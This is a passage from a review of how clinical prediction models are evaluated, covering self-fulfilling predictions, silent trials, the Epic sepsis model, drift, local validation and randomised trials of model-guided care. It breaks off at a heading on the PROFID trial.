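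Models with similar AUROCs on patients with known outcomes gave substantially different predictions for patients whose outcomes were unknown. Training a model to agree better with the experts generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes. The usual tests, which use only known outcomes, leave out the patients for whom the decision was hardest. Agreement with the experts can't establish which model is best, because the experts may be wrong.

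### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

Before deciding whether to replace the 69-year-old patient's generator, his cardiologist would ideally know his risk of dying within five years with a new one and his risk without. van Geloven and colleagues call this prediction under interventions. It requires more than an ordinary model does:

- **An exact question.** The developers must define which patients face the choice, when they face it and what each option involves. "No new generator" could mean none for five years, or none until the next arrhythmia.
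- **Patients who went each way.** The data must include people who did and didn't get a new generator, followed from the moment of the decision.
- **The reasons for each choice.** Doctors may leave a flat battery in place when a patient is already dying. Unless the analysis accounts for this, going without a generator will look more dangerous than it is. The data must therefore include whatever influenced both the choice and the outcome, even if the finished model does not use it as a predictor.

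With such data, analysts can, for example, give extra weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them. This makes the treated and untreated groups more alike, but only in recorded characteristics. A randomised trial removes the problem at the start of treatment, but trials are often too small to estimate individual risks, and they exclude many of the patients doctors see.

Even accurate predictions of a patient's risk with and without treatment may give a poor estimate of the treatment's benefit. Suppose a patient's true risk is 11% without treatment and 10% with it, and a model predicts 12% and 9%. Each prediction is off by one percentage point, but the predicted benefit is three points instead of one.

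Smit, Kent and Krijthe (2026) discuss SYNTAX II in *Prediction of Platelet Transfusion Outcomes in Preterm Newborns With Severe Thrombocytopenia*, a letter about a model for choosing when to transfuse. SYNTAX II predicted survival after two treatments for blocked heart arteries, bypass surgery and widening the artery from inside. It was well calibrated in both treatment groups, with C-indexes of 0.64 to 0.69, but its predicted differences between the treatments had little or no relation to the observed ones. Smit and colleagues recommend testing the predicted differences directly, ideally in trial data. An analyst can divide patients into four groups by predicted benefit and compare the treatments' results within each group.

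Analysts can also calculate a form of net benefit for models that predict treatment benefit. *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials* warns that such models can harm patients who would accept a treatment for even a small gain, because some would be told to go without a treatment that would help them.

### Self-fulfilling predictions

When doctors act on a model's predictions, they change the outcomes later used to test it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients while its AUROC stays the same or rises.

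In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival, then treats only patients with a good predicted outlook. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The numbers below are invented, for 100 patients with each type of tumour.

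| Tumour | Predicted survival | Survivors when everyone was treated | Survivors when only slow-growing tumours were treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40 | 20 |

Twenty more patients die, and the AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

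The proof covers a deliberately simple case. A single yes-or-no fact divides patients into two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. The hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and now treats only one group. If the treatment helps both groups and goes to the one with the better outlook, the AUROC cannot fall. Whether a change in AUROC is good news depends on the old policy and on whom the hospital now treats:

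| Patients treated under the model | Previous policy | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

In the last row, a successful model looks worse after the hospital adopts it. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a warning that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse. If doctors prevent the collapse with fluids and drugs, the warning counts as a false alarm. They suggest recording how often clinicians follow a model's advice, which would help distinguish a model that succeeds in this way from one that is wrong.

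Retraining can make the harmful kind of loop worse. In another of their examples, a model estimates a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients with failing lungs, and the hospital denies ECMO to anyone with an estimate below 10%. The patients die, and a model retrained on the new records estimates a 0% chance for similar patients.

A calibration check would have exposed the radiotherapy problem, because the model predicted 40 survivors among patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20 survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either no group's treatment changed or it changed only where the treatment made no difference to the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

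A model can improve a decision without changing the outcome it predicts, because that outcome is rarely all that matters. If a model identified people whose survival a defibrillator would not affect, withholding the device would spare them infections and unnecessary shocks. Their survival would not change, so the model would remain as well calibrated for survival as before.

Other researchers have questioned how far the danger extends in practice. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, Ian Simpson, a biomedical informatics researcher at Edinburgh, says that Britain's health service does not yet use outcome prediction models widely, and that the problem is less serious for diagnostic tools. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* points out that doctors' pessimistic forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. It suggests that developers give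 less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced and learn from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. Those patients may be unusual, however, because their doctors probably saw some reason for hope.

van Amsterdam and colleagues used simulations, not hospital records, so they show that the harm can occur with ordinary treatment effects but not how often it does. Most hospitals also treat some patients and not others before a model arrives, which the proof does not cover. They recommend randomised trials to find out whether a model helps.

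### What net benefit leaves out

The net benefit calculation depends on the labels being correct. Suppose a quarter of the Berlin patients' treated arrhythmias would have stopped harmlessly on their own, including 10 of the 40 that the model caught. If only dangerous arrhythmias count as events, the model has 30 true positives and 54 false positives, and its net benefit falls from 0.144 to 0.090.

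The calculation also assumes that doctors act on every flagged patient and no one else. If they acted on only a random half of the flagged patients, the net benefit would be 0.072, less than the 0.085 from acting on everyone. Doctors who were good at spotting false alarms could achieve more than the calculated net benefit.

A risk threshold also needs to state the period it covers. The Berlin model does not predict risk over a fixed period or account for deaths from other causes, so a doctor cannot tell which threshold to apply to its predictions.

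Above all, the formula counts every true positive as a benefit, whether or not acting on it would have helped. If extra clinic visits prevented no arrhythmias and did the patients no other good, finding those 40 Berlin patients would not benefit them, but the calculated net benefit would still be 0.144. *CoRe-WM* (2026), which uses breast scans to predict how tumours will respond to drugs, presents its decision curve as exploratory because nobody had changed a patient's treatment and observed the result.

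## Prospective observation of models in hospitals

A retrospective test uses records that staff have already completed and corrected. A model running in a hospital can use only the data available when it makes a prediction. Silent evaluation tests a model under those conditions by running it on current patients and storing its predictions without showing them to clinicians. Once the outcomes are known, researchers compare them with the stored predictions.

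### Late data and wrong file formats

Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021, *Mind the Performance Gap*) ran a model at the University of Michigan's hospital without showing clinicians its predictions. The model predicts which patients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that spreads in hospitals. They had trained it on a research database that received records between a day and a week after staff entered them. That was too slow for daily predictions, so they built a second data feed with a delay of less than eight hours. After a year, they extracted the same 26,864 hospital stays from the research database and ran the model on them again.

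| Source of data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Research database, 2019–20 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| Research database, 2020–21 | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| Live feed, 2020–21 | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows differ only in the year, so they show the effect of changes in patients and care. The last two cover the same patients, so they show the effect of the live feed. The feed lowered the AUROC by 0.016, which could be due to chance. The paper concludes that the feed mattered more than the change of year, but this is true only of the AUROC, because nearly all of the worsening in the Brier score came with the change of year.

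The Brier scores also show that this model's output should not be read as a probability. Since 0.7% of patients caught the infection, predicting the average risk for every patient would have scored about 0.007.

The silent run revealed faults that had not shown up in the research database. The live system failed on 10 of 356 days. For 46 patients, the live score differed from the score calculated later by more than half the scale, and 41 of these patients had been in hospital on many of the days when the system failed. The live feed also supplied inaccurate medication histories. In the first half of the study, replacing them with the research database's version raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787.

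A software mismatch can do far more damage. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a Toronto model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on images set aside from the original collection but 0.50 in the silent run, where it flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger and more often had the blockage on the right side, but allowing for age and side barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs before the model read them raised the AUROC to 0.85.

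The team found that remedy by trying several on the same images, so the figure of 0.85 is somewhat optimistic. They then retrained the model and ran it silently on new patients, where its AUROC was 0.91. Doctors had seen none of the predictions, so the fault had not affected any infant's care.

Silent runs can also reveal that a study selected its patients in a way that no hospital could when using the model. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes Stanford software for running models inside health records, gives the example of excluding patients using facts known only after the prediction. The Berlin defibrillator model, which used the last readings before each therapy, would have a similar problem.

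### What a silent run cannot show

Because clinicians don't see the model's predictions during a silent run, it provides no evidence about how they would act on them. They might ignore a correct warning or give antibiotics to every patient the model flags. *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly argues that silent use can test the accuracy and reliability of software that reads tissue samples, but not whether the software saves pathologists time or changes their decisions.

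Silent runs are also more practical for outcomes that occur soon after the prediction. Sepsis usually appears within days. Defibrillator therapy is much slower, but a large clinic could see enough events within a year for a rough check of the model. In the Berlin development group, about 13.5 patients per 100 had a first appropriate therapy per year of follow-up. A clinic following 500 similar recipients would see about 68 in a year, enough to estimate the ratio of observed to expected events to within about 25%. Five-year predictions would still need five years of follow-up to check.

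*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of models for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, recommends fixing the model before the silent trial starts. It also recommends that researchers check calibration, delays, missing data and how often patients fall outside the groups the model can handle. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), a review of silent trials found large differences in how teams run them and what they measure, and a lack of clear guidelines.

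### Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared independent tests of several Epic tools with the company's own figures.

| Epic tool | Pooled AUROC in independent tests | AUROC reported by Epic |
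|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The deterioration tool performed about as well as its developer, Epic, had reported, so developers' figures are not always too high. For sepsis, the pooled AUROC of 0.65 comes from 11 sets of results. Nine of these are from hospitals in one network, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The confidence interval for the average is 0.61 to 0.70, but a rough 95% prediction interval for another hospital, calculated from the same 11 results, is 0.50 to 0.80.

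Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits in Houston, where the model was showing alerts to staff. Of 5,433 visits with sepsis, 2,253 had an alert at some point, but only 550 had one in the six hours before sepsis began. Half of the alerts in patients with sepsis came after it had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

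### Version 2 in four health systems

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which uses gradient boosting and which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems that had each tuned the model first. To compare the health systems, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

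| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC per patient | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value per patient | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Positive predictive value per prediction, next four hours | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The scores run from 0 to 100, but a given score does not mean the same thing at every hospital. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Each hospital therefore has to choose its threshold from its own data.

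The AUROC was higher where more sepsis began in the emergency department, and Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis acquired outside hospital is easier to predict. The mix of patients probably raised the AUROC too. At Emory and MetroHealth, half of the visits without sepsis lasted about five hours or less, so the model had many very low-risk patients to rank below those with sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its positive predictive value was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

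The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without an available blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable that early without one. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the excluded cases are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there and between 48% and 54% at the other three.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

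The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Researchers can evaluate it per patient, by checking whether the score crossed the threshold at any time before sepsis began, or per prediction, by checking whether sepsis followed each score within a set period, such as four hours.

Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold ten hours after she arrives and stays above it until sepsis begins at hour 40. Counting per patient gives one success, but counting per prediction gives 120 scores above the threshold, of which only the 16 in the last four hours are correct and the other 104 are false positives.

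In the four health systems, the positive predictive value was 0.13 to 0.26 when calculated per patient, but only 0.02 to 0.04 when calculated per prediction. Staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 high scores to find one case of sepsis that began in the next four hours. The per-patient analysis is a reasonable guide for a decision that staff make once, such as putting someone on a watch list, but nurses need the per-prediction analysis when deciding whether to call a doctor right away.

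Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran version 2 silently at three hospitals near Boston, without tuning it. Over 31,951 hospital visits, the AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. They argue that the usual per-patient analysis overstates a model's performance. For patients with sepsis, their per-patient analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, which ignores any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of under five hours, against nearly seven days for those with it, so there was little time for a false alarm.

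Tuttle and colleagues' AUROC of 0.62 is well below the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues found per prediction over four hours. Tuning may explain some of the gap, but the calculations also differ. Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate AUROCs for each hour after arrival. Most sepsis began in the first 12 hours, so giving new arrivals higher scores can raise a model's AUROC in a pooled analysis, but not in one that compares only patients who arrived equally long ago.

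### Alert burden

Alert burden is the work and interruption that a model's warnings cause. At the Michigan threshold, the published figures imply that the model would have flagged about 50 patients a day, about seven of whom developed sepsis. Staff who keep finding nothing wrong may stop paying attention to the warnings, including the correct ones.

Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for a few hours after the first. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour silence would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though most of those remaining would still be false. The silence can also hide a useful warning. If a nurse dismisses a false alarm at noon and the patient starts to deteriorate at four, an eight-hour silence blocks the next alert until eight.

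When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Part of that fall may be artificial, because the silent hours after a correct alert can count as missed sepsis even though staff have already been warned. A better test would measure whether each patient with sepsis had at least one alert early enough to act on, and how many alerts staff received in total.

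### Alerts before doctors suspect sepsis

A model's warning is of little use if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. Data on what staff do can be enough to predict outcomes. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) cites work on about 42.9 million hospital stays, in which models were given only administrative data and records of care-team activity, with no test results, vital signs or notes. These models performed nearly as well as published models that used the full health record.

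Wong and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the cases the model detected, its median lead over the first order ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan, much longer than the zero minutes in Houston.

Clinicians could see the alerts, however, and some of those orders may have been responses to them. If a nurse sees an alert at two o'clock and a doctor orders a culture at four, the alert is counted as two hours ahead of the doctor, even though the doctor might not have suspected infection without it. Such orders can also count toward the patient's Sepsis-3 label.

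This also affects the comparison between the two versions. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and did worse than version 2 at every site. But version 1 ran silently while version 2 sent the alerts, so only version 2's alerts could influence the labels in its favour.

The effect was probably small. Wong and colleagues point out that recorded sepsis did not become more common after the switch, and that staff had already been receiving alerts from version 1. The silent tests provide stronger evidence. In them, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 near Boston and 0.89 for Sepsis-3 in the Mass General Brigham study of three definitions. Both are within the range Wong and colleagues found, so live alerts are unlikely to account for most of the model's performance.

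### Drift

A model's performance can drift, or change over time, as patients, treatments or record-keeping change. Between the two years of the Michigan infection study, 116 of the model's 8,070 inputs became significantly more or less common, mostly those for drugs and for where in the hospital patients had stayed. The second year fell during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Hospitals usually look for drift by recalculating a model's performance at regular intervals. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent run of a model at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London. The model predicts how long children admitted to the heart services will stay. The paper gives monthly results for six months and 1,052 admissions, or about 175 a month.

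Monthly checks work for an outcome that every patient has, such as length of stay, but are much less informative for rare events. The Michigan study recorded 188 infections in a year, or about 16 a month. With 16 events, a perfectly calibrated model could easily have a monthly O:E ratio from 0.61 to 1.63. Waiting a year would give a more precise estimate, but the model might have been wrong for most of that time.

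Checks on the model's inputs and outputs give a faster warning because they don't have to wait for patients' outcomes. If the share of patients with a recorded blood count halves overnight, or the model suddenly flags twice as many people, someone should look at the data feed that day. These checks would catch a failed feed or a new file format, but not an improvement in treatment that lowers patients' risk and leaves the inputs unchanged.

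### Monitoring a model that changes treatment

Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients in a silent run and 20 of them develop sepsis, a positive predictive value of 20%. The hospital then turns the alerts on, and the model flags another 100 similar patients. Once clinicians respond to the alerts, the outcomes no longer show what would have happened without the alerts.

| What staff do after the alerts | Flagged patients recorded as having sepsis | Positive predictive value |
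|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20% |
| Treat early, which prevents organ damage in 5 | 15 | 15% |
| Order cultures and antibiotics that make 10 others meet the definition | 30 | 30% |
| Both | 25 | 25% |

The model and the patients' underlying risk are the same in every row, but effective early treatment makes the model look worse and extra testing makes it look better. If alerts prevented as many cases through treatment as they added through testing, the total would not change, so a stable sepsis rate, like the one Wong and colleagues report, does not rule out either effect.

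A defibrillator clinic would face the same difficulty. If doctors gave high-risk patients a drug that suppresses arrhythmias, or set their devices to wait longer before acting, the devices would deliver less therapy and the model would appear to overestimate those patients' risk. Recalibrating it would lower the predicted risk for the patients who most needed the extra care.

The results of the silent run are useful because they are the last measurement that the model could not have influenced. After the silent run, a hospital can record how staff respond to alerts and audit a sample of outcomes. Withholding alerts from some patients at random, which the *DEPLOYR* software allows, is the most reliable way to learn what would have happened without the alerts.

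### Repeated local validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, argue that hospitals should stop treating external validation as the main test of a model. Besides the limits that Van Calster and colleagues describe, they object that researchers often choose external data for their availability. Many models also use facts about how a hospital works, such as which tests doctors order and when. Youssef and colleagues would want to know how a readmission model could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

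They propose recurring local validation, an idea taken from the software industry, where engineers routinely monitor and update models. A hospital would first test the model on its own past records, then run it silently, tune it with the data collected and switch it on. The hospital would then repeat the tests at regular intervals and update the model when performance fell.

The sepsis results support local testing. Version 1's performance varied widely within a single hospital network, and version 2 needed thresholds from 14 to 37. A fifth health system could not have learned which threshold to use from an external test.

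The proposal is harder to carry out in a small hospital. A hospital that sees 2,000 patients a year, 3.3% of whom develop sepsis, has 66 cases a year. That number gives an O:E ratio accurate to within about 27% and is far too small for tuning a complex model. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* describes a network in which two of three sites had too few patients to meet guidelines for adapting a model. When the researchers applied the large site's model at the smaller ones, discrimination changed only slightly, but calibration became moderately worse.

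Staff and money are also short. The review *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* found that several studies mentioned a lack of technical infrastructure and of people to train and validate models. It suggests partnerships with university hospitals, which could share data and staff.

A hospital's own labels may be no more accurate than those from other hospitals. Repeating the test every year would carry the same label errors into each result, and tuning the model to those labels would build the errors into the model. A label audit would help, but it needs additional staff, and small hospitals are already short of staff.

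Youssef and colleagues go too far in suggesting that external validation may be unnecessary. A hospital choosing a model has not yet run it silently on its own patients, and a small hospital may never have enough events for a precise local test. Both can use results from many other hospitals to judge whether the model is worth trying. A modest local test can then check that the inputs arrive correctly, that the threshold flags a manageable number of patients and that the predictions are not badly wrong.

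### How many hospitals test their models

Most US hospitals that use predictive models report testing at least some of them locally. In a national survey, 71% of hospitals said they had such models in their health-record systems in 2024 (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*).

| Check using data from the hospital or its health system, 2024 | At least a few models | All or most models |
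|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias between groups of patients | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after the model went live | 79% | 58% |

In 2023, 63% of hospitals with predictive models tested all or most of them for accuracy, and the share rose in 2024. But only 41% of independent hospitals with such models did so in 2024, compared with 76% of hospitals in a larger system and 59% of critical access hospitals, which are small and remote.

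These figures probably overstate how much local testing takes place. About half of the hospitals replied, usually through one senior member of staff, and the survey did not cover the quality of the tests. A hospital could also answer yes if its parent system had tested the model on patients elsewhere. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models.

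*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 69% of hospitals used some kind of predictive model in the 2025 survey. After adjustment for other differences, hospitals in a larger system were 24 percentage points more likely to use one than independent hospitals, and hospitals with Epic's health-record system were 21 points more likely than those with another company's.

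## Randomised trials of care with and without a model

A randomised trial shows what would have happened without a model by randomly choosing which patients' care includes it. Researchers can then compare how many patients in each group die, have a heart attack or return to hospital.

For a trial to show a benefit, the model has to flag the right patients, clinicians have to notice the flag and change the patient's care in response, and that change has to help. If a trial counts only deaths and finds no benefit, researchers can't tell which of these steps failed, so they should also record the tests, drugs and procedures that patients receive.

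Large studies without randomisation can't settle whether a model helps. Papers on TREWS, a sepsis alert used in five US hospitals, found that patients got treatment sooner when staff confirmed the alert within three hours. But Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transforming sepsis management* that the study had no group without the alert. Staff may confirm alerts fastest when sepsis is obvious, and they would probably treat those patients quickly even without the alert.

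### Randomising patients, clinicians or hospitals

Randomising individual patients usually requires the fewest participants, but the same doctor may then treat patients in both groups. If she learns from the model's alerts to look for something, she may look for it in everyone, which is called contamination. Suppose a model would cut deaths from 10% to 8%, but doctors apply what they learn from it to half of the comparison patients. Deaths in that group would fall to 9%, so the trial would show only half the true benefit, and detecting it would take about four times as many patients.

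Researchers can reduce contamination by randomising clinicians instead of patients. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) describes a trial that assigned 120 primary care teams either to see a model's reading of their patients' electrocardiograms or to work as usual. Some contamination is still possible in this design because colleagues in different teams can talk to each other.

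Randomising whole hospitals mostly avoids this, but patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information. The design effect is the number of times more patients such a trial needs:

design effect = 1 + (patients per hospital − 1) × ICC

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between hospitals. *Effectiveness of GRACE risk score in patients admitted to hospital* (Gale, Stocken and colleagues, 2023) reports the UKGRIS trial, in which the average group had 80 patients and the ICC for time spent in hospital was 0.015. The design effect was therefore 2.2, so the trial's 3,050 patients gave about as much information on this outcome as 1,400 individually randomised patients. Randomising hospitals would have been more efficient than randomising patients only if contamination in a patient-randomised trial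 had reduced the measured benefit by more than about a third.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital starts with usual care and switches to the new approach at a randomly chosen time. Analysts have to separate the effect of the new approach from other changes over the same months. The European Society of Cardiology describes a stepped-wedge trial at 20 hospitals in 11 countries that compared two schedules for repeating a blood test for heart attacks.

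### Two alerts that lowered mortality

In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a model that uses an electrocardiogram to estimate a patient's risk of death. They randomised 15,965 patients of 39 doctors in Taiwan. The doctor received a warning if a patient in the alert group scored higher than 95% of the people used to set the scale. About a tenth of the trial's patients scored that high. The message included a request to "intensively attend to the patient's conditions", according to The Educated Patient's *ECG alerts powered by AI could reduce deadly cardiac events*, but there is no specific treatment in that wording.

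Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the other group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in two groups, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). Among patients with high-risk tracings it was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90), and high-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care. Reassuringly, the benefit was mainly in the patients who triggered warnings.

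The size of the benefit is much less certain. A trial needs about 24,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.6%, and smaller trials that reach significance tend to overestimate effects. Among patients with high-risk tracings, 0.2% in the alert group and 2.4% in the other group died of cardiac causes. These percentages probably represent about two deaths and 19 deaths, a reduction of about nine in ten, which is more than a warning is likely to achieve.

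Doctors could have patients in both groups, so the alerts may also have improved care for the comparison patients, which would have hidden some of the benefit. But if the alerts drew doctors' attention away from the comparison patients, the trial would have overestimated the benefit. Several of the researchers may also profit from use of the algorithm outside Taiwan's military hospitals. Lin and colleagues accept that they don't fully know how the alert reduced deaths.

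The CONCERN model relies on how nurses document their patients, because nurses tend to watch and write about a patient more when they are worried. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the model over 60,893 hospital stays. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the trial randomised 74 hospital units, and 0.55% of patients died in hospital in units with the model, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death per 250 stays. Patient Safety Solutions gives an adjusted hazard ratio of 0.64. The unadjusted ratio of the death rates is 0.58, so part of the raw difference probably came from differences between the units' patients.

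A common criticism of sepsis models is that a model that learns from staff behaviour may only repeat what clinicians already know. CONCERN may have helped by doing just that, since it could alert a doctor to a nurse's worry that the doctor had not heard about. A retrospective test could have measured how well the model predicted deaths, but not whether passing on that worry would prevent deaths.

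### Trials that found no benefit

The RAPIDxAI trial tested a tool for patients with raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The tool estimated the probability that the cause was a type 1 heart attack, the kind usually caused by a clot in a heart artery, and recommended treatment. The American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024) reports that the trial randomised 12 emergency departments in South Australia, with 3,029 patients. Within six months, 26.0% of patients in departments with the tool died of cardiovascular causes, had a heart attack or had an unplanned cardiovascular readmission, compared with 26.4% in the others. The hazard ratio was 0.99 (0.86 to 1.14). A calculation that ignored the grouping of patients into departments would give almost exactly the same interval, so the reported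 one may be too narrow.

Clinicians did respond to the tool. Among patients classified as having a type 1 heart attack, 82% received statins with the tool and 68% without it. Among the other patients, 5.2% with the tool and 9.4% without it had angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries taken through a thin tube.

These changes in treatment were probably too small to affect the main outcome. If statins cut events over six months by a fifth, giving them to another 14% of patients would lower the event rate from 26.4% to about 25.7%, which a trial of this size could not detect. Sparing patients an invasive test is a benefit in itself, and deaths and heart attacks within 30 days were no more common with the tool (0.86%) than without it (1.1%).

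In the UKGRIS trial, using the GRACE score hardly changed doctors' treatment decisions. The score, developed from an international heart attack registry, predicts death and other events, and guidelines recommend it for choosing treatment. Gale and colleagues randomised 38 English hospitals or groups of hospitals to use the score or continue as usual for patients with a suspected heart attack of the less severe type or a related emergency. Within a year, 34.0% of patients in the GRACE hospitals had a cardiovascular event included in the main outcome, compared with 36.2% in the usual-care hospitals (hazard ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.68 to 1.16).

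| Care received by eligible patients | GRACE hospitals | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 96% | 95% |
| Statins | 93% | 92% |
| Angiography within 72 hours | 56% | 51% |
| Angiography within 24 hours, for high-risk patients | 13% | 12% |
| Test of the left ventricle's function | 54% | 65% |
| Cardiac rehabilitation | 66% | 52% |
| All recommended care | 77% | 75% |

Nearly everyone already received the drugs, so the score could hardly increase their use. Early angiography had far more room to increase, but doctors seldom ordered it even when the score was high. Gale and colleagues suggest that doctors doubted the evidence for early angiography and may have overridden the score. Even if doctors had followed the score, patients might not have done better. In an Australian trial of the same score with 2,318 patients, doctors used more early invasive treatment, but deaths and heart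 attacks did not fall significantly, as Gale (2025) notes in *Effectiveness of the GRACE risk score*.

UKGRIS does not rule out a useful effect, since its confidence interval includes a 32% reduction in events. Staff knew their hospital's group when they recruited patients, and 24% of patients in the GRACE hospitals had a high score, compared with 32% in the other hospitals. Adjusting for this difference did not change the conclusion. Chris Gale, the chief investigator, says in the British Heart Foundation's *UKGRIS trial* that the score may be more valuable in countries where good care is harder to deliver.

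Two other trials suggest that doctors often don't act on a prediction alone. In REVEAL-HF, an alert showed doctors at four Yale-affiliated centres the estimated one-year risk of death for some patients with heart failure when the doctors entered orders. Referrals to palliative care rose with risk, but no more with the alert than without it, according to the trade publication AJMC. The lead investigator told The Hospitalist that many clinicians may pay little attention to such alerts. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* tested a model for detecting weak hearts in hospital patients. Doctors ordered ultrasound scans for 17.1% of patients with the model and 17.3% without it, and deaths did not differ either.

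### How many trials there are

In 2024, the cardiologist Eric Topol counted 88 published randomised trials of medical AI (*When medical AI is lifesaving*). The count includes trials of image-reading software as well as risk models. Most trials measured intermediate results, such as whether doctors found a polyp, and none had been designed mainly to reduce deaths until Lin and colleagues' trial in Taiwan. In a later systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, theirs was still the only trial to report a mortality benefit as its main outcome.

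The share of trials with positive results means little without knowing what each trial compared. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reviews seven trials of early detection and prevention and concludes that AI consistently improved diagnostic rates. One of these trials, by Hill and colleagues, used a model to choose which primary care patients in England to test for atrial fibrillation. Among high-risk patients, doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm in 5.6% of the model group and 4.9% of the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 1.15, confidence interval 0.77 to 1.73).

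The favourable figure in that trial, 9.4% against 4.9%, comes from comparing only the people who took the tests to everyone in the comparison group. People who accept a test may differ from those who don't, so randomisation no longer protects this comparison from bias.

### The PROFID trial

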